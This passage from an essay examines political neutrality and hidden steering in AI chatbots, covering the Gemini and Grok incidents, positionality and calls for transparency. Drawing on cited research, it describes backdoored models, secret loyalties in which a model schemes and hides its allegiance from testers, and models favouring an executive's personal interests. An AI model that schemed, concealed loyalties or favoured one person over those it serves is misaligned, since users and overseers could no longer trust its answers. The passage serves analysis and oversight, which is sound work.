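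*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls, who, writing about governments, distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to summarize the rent-control debate fairly, without helping either side, has a neutral aim. If a tenant who has only ever heard one side reads the summary and changes her mind, its effect is not neutral, but it would be strange to call that a fault in the summary.

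The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* applies this idea to AI. It proposes eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to individual answers, where the model can refuse a question, avoid it, set out every reasonable view, or label a slanted answer as slanted. Three apply to a whole system, including disclosure of how it works. The last applies to the market, where several models with different outlooks may together be more neutral than any one of them.

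*Embracing Contradiction* reports that every technique had drawbacks when researchers tested nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored 100% for safety but badly for usefulness. Presenting every reasonable view was fair but risked overwhelming users with information. Developers therefore still have to choose which drawbacks to accept, and a government office and a debating club might sensibly choose differently. Brookings similarly concludes that companies can't eliminate political bias but can reduce it with better safeguards, more varied raters and a shared standard for measuring it.

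Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that neutrality should not be the goal for this kind of model. In November 2026 they proposed that people discuss a language model's positionality instead of its bias. "Positionality" comes from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that everyone sees the world from a particular social position and should be open about it. "Bias" implies a deviation from some correct standard, but researchers often don't define that standard. One review they cite found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models had no working definition of bias.

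Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a model's answers reflect a particular viewpoint. Companies tend to present their models as having no viewpoint, while an opposing theory holds that a model trained on so much human writing reflects every viewpoint. But a company chose the text, raters judged the answers, a product team wrote the system prompt, and the user's questions shaped the conversation. Each layer inherits the slants of the one below, and the people working on it may try to hide them. For the rent-control chatbot, the paper's question would be whose choices produced the summary and who will take responsibility for them, not how far the summary is from the centre.

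Murray-Rust and colleagues answer two objections to applying positionality to chatbots. The first is that scholars developed the concept partly to explain why people ignore what marginalised groups know, so applying it to corporate software may seem wrong. They reply that people believe chatbots more than they should, and that the concept can expose this too. The second is that a language model is not a person who can be held responsible for what it says. They agree, and say they are describing how people treat a model's output without claiming that the model is a real speaker.

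The proposal works better for some cases than others. There is no agreed standard for measuring bias on rent control, and it helps to know who chose the emphasis. Gemini's pictures of German soldiers can be checked against the historical record, and they were wrong. The paper accepts that "bias" remains a useful term where a law or a benchmark supplies the standard. Being honest about a model's position also doesn't make the position a good one. A Chinese developer could openly state that its chatbot follows the Communist Party's line, and a Uyghur user would still get a misleading answer about Xinjiang.

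### Steering that works perfectly

Some critics would worry most about political tuning that works as intended. If a few people can change what millions of users read without the users being able to tell, those people have power that nobody gave them and nobody else can check. The better the tuning works, the fewer strange answers there will be to reveal it. On this argument, aligning a chatbot more closely with its developer's wishes would make hidden steering more dangerous.

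Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, argued for transparency on similar grounds in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* in May 2025, two days after Grok began to bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. She thinks that owners will always encode some values in their systems and that nobody can, or should, remove them all, but she objects to hiding them. She noted that Musk had accused Google of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming" over Gemini, and that his own chatbot was now imposing a clear political stance.

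She suggested that companies publish their system prompts, with a record of each version, and keep audit trails for their models' outputs. They would also disclose when they had adjusted a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. Just before she posted the article, xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, and she wondered whether this would be "transparency theater". The published files helped outsiders, but by July they had turned out to be incomplete.

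The obvious objection is that a political slant is easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, studied ways in which somebody might secretly make a model serve an outsider's or insider's interests. They distinguish three kinds of subversion:

- a systematic ideological bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party;
- a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger;
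- a secret loyalty, which makes the model scheme for somebody's benefit in many different situations, without needing a trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying of these. It appears consistently, so a tester can find it by asking the model enough political questions, whereas a backdoor can stay dormant throughout a test. They regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat, because a scheming model could hide its loyalty from the people examining it. In June 2026 they judged that models could not yet do this but might soon.

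Their ranking is persuasive for a broad, crude slant. Researchers have found the usual left lean many times without leaked documents. But finding out who wanted a lean is harder than detecting it, as the disputes over Grok show. A general test of a chatbot's politics would also miss a narrow slant, such as one that favoured one side only on a local housing referendum, in the week before the vote. Banerjee and Aarne add that official tests of bias can become politicised, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and that removing a bias can be much harder than detecting it.

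They are particularly concerned about executives, because a chief executive often has the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence any internal review. News organisations and social media companies already enforce an outlook through editorial policies, so "editorial standards" are hard to distinguish from "enforced loyalty", and they think autonomous AI systems could erase the distinction. A newspaper owner who wants a dishonest article needs a reporter to write it and an editor to approve it, and either can refuse, resign or tell a rival paper. The owner of a chatbot may need only one engineer, and the chatbot will then write the dishonest article for everyone who asks.

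Another objection is that hidden political messages persuade few people, as in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income. But a slanted chatbot has much more opportunity to persuade when users ask it about politics directly, and the argument about power doesn't depend entirely on the size of the effect. Users could reasonably object to a company secretly trying to influence an election, even if the attempt failed.

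Whether political tuning is a safety problem depends partly on how safety is defined. Limiting safety to unintended outcomes is awkward, because Grok's May 2025 replies would then count as a safety failure if they came from an employee's edit that the company didn't expect, but not if the owner had ordered that edit.

A model can also favour somebody without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money at first and paid off later. The models' recommendations favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to. The paper attributes this to the reporting relationship rather than to concerns about the company or the project. If the same tendency affects political answers, a chatbot could favour its owner without the owner ever asking it to. Finding such favouritism therefore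 wouldn't prove that anybody had planted it, and a company could truthfully say that its prompts contained no such order.

### Wanted, done, disclosed: four cases

Distinguishing what a developer wanted, what the model did and what users were told helps show which argument applies to each case. The table includes Gab's Arya as an example of a publicly announced slant.

| Case | Wanted? | Done? | Disclosed? | Best description |
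|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Variety, yes; historical errors and refusals, no | Yes, and far beyond what Google wanted | Only in general terms | Policy choice, then control failure |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | By whoever made the edit; not by xAI, it says | Mostly | No | Hidden steering |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | No, according to xAI | Not applicable: no known instruction | Visible to users, but not announced | Control failure |
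| Gab's Arya | Yes | Partly | Yes | Policy choice |

Google made a choice about values when it had Gemini show varied footballers, but the German soldiers were a mistake. Critics who treat the soldiers as proof of Google's values and defenders who treat the whole affair as a bug both fail to separate the choice from the mistake.

How to classify the May 2025 Grok incident depends on who made the edit. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". An edit by a rogue employee would be both secret and unauthorised, while one ordered by Musk would be secret but arguably authorised. Users were in the same position either way. The steering was also clumsy. DiResta observed that Grok kept raising "white genocide" while telling people that the claim was highly contested. If Grok was in fact instructed to accept the claim, it followed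 that instruction only in part.

Grok 4's searches are harder to classify, since nobody is known to have ordered them. The behaviour is more like the favouritism in *Loyalty Capture* that nobody ordered than a deliberately planted loyalty. Publishing the system prompt would not have warned anyone, because the prompt didn't mention Musk. Users caught the behaviour because the app displayed the model's searches and a summary of its reasoning. In a case like this, a record of the model's actions is more useful than the developer's written instructions.

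Arya is the simplest case for anyone who thinks political tuning is a policy choice, since Gab announces the slant and people can use something else. Its inconsistency complicates this a little, because people who choose Arya for its politics can't rely on getting them. In Brookings' quizzes, Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots, and it rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. But it changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and half of its answers in The Washington Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments.
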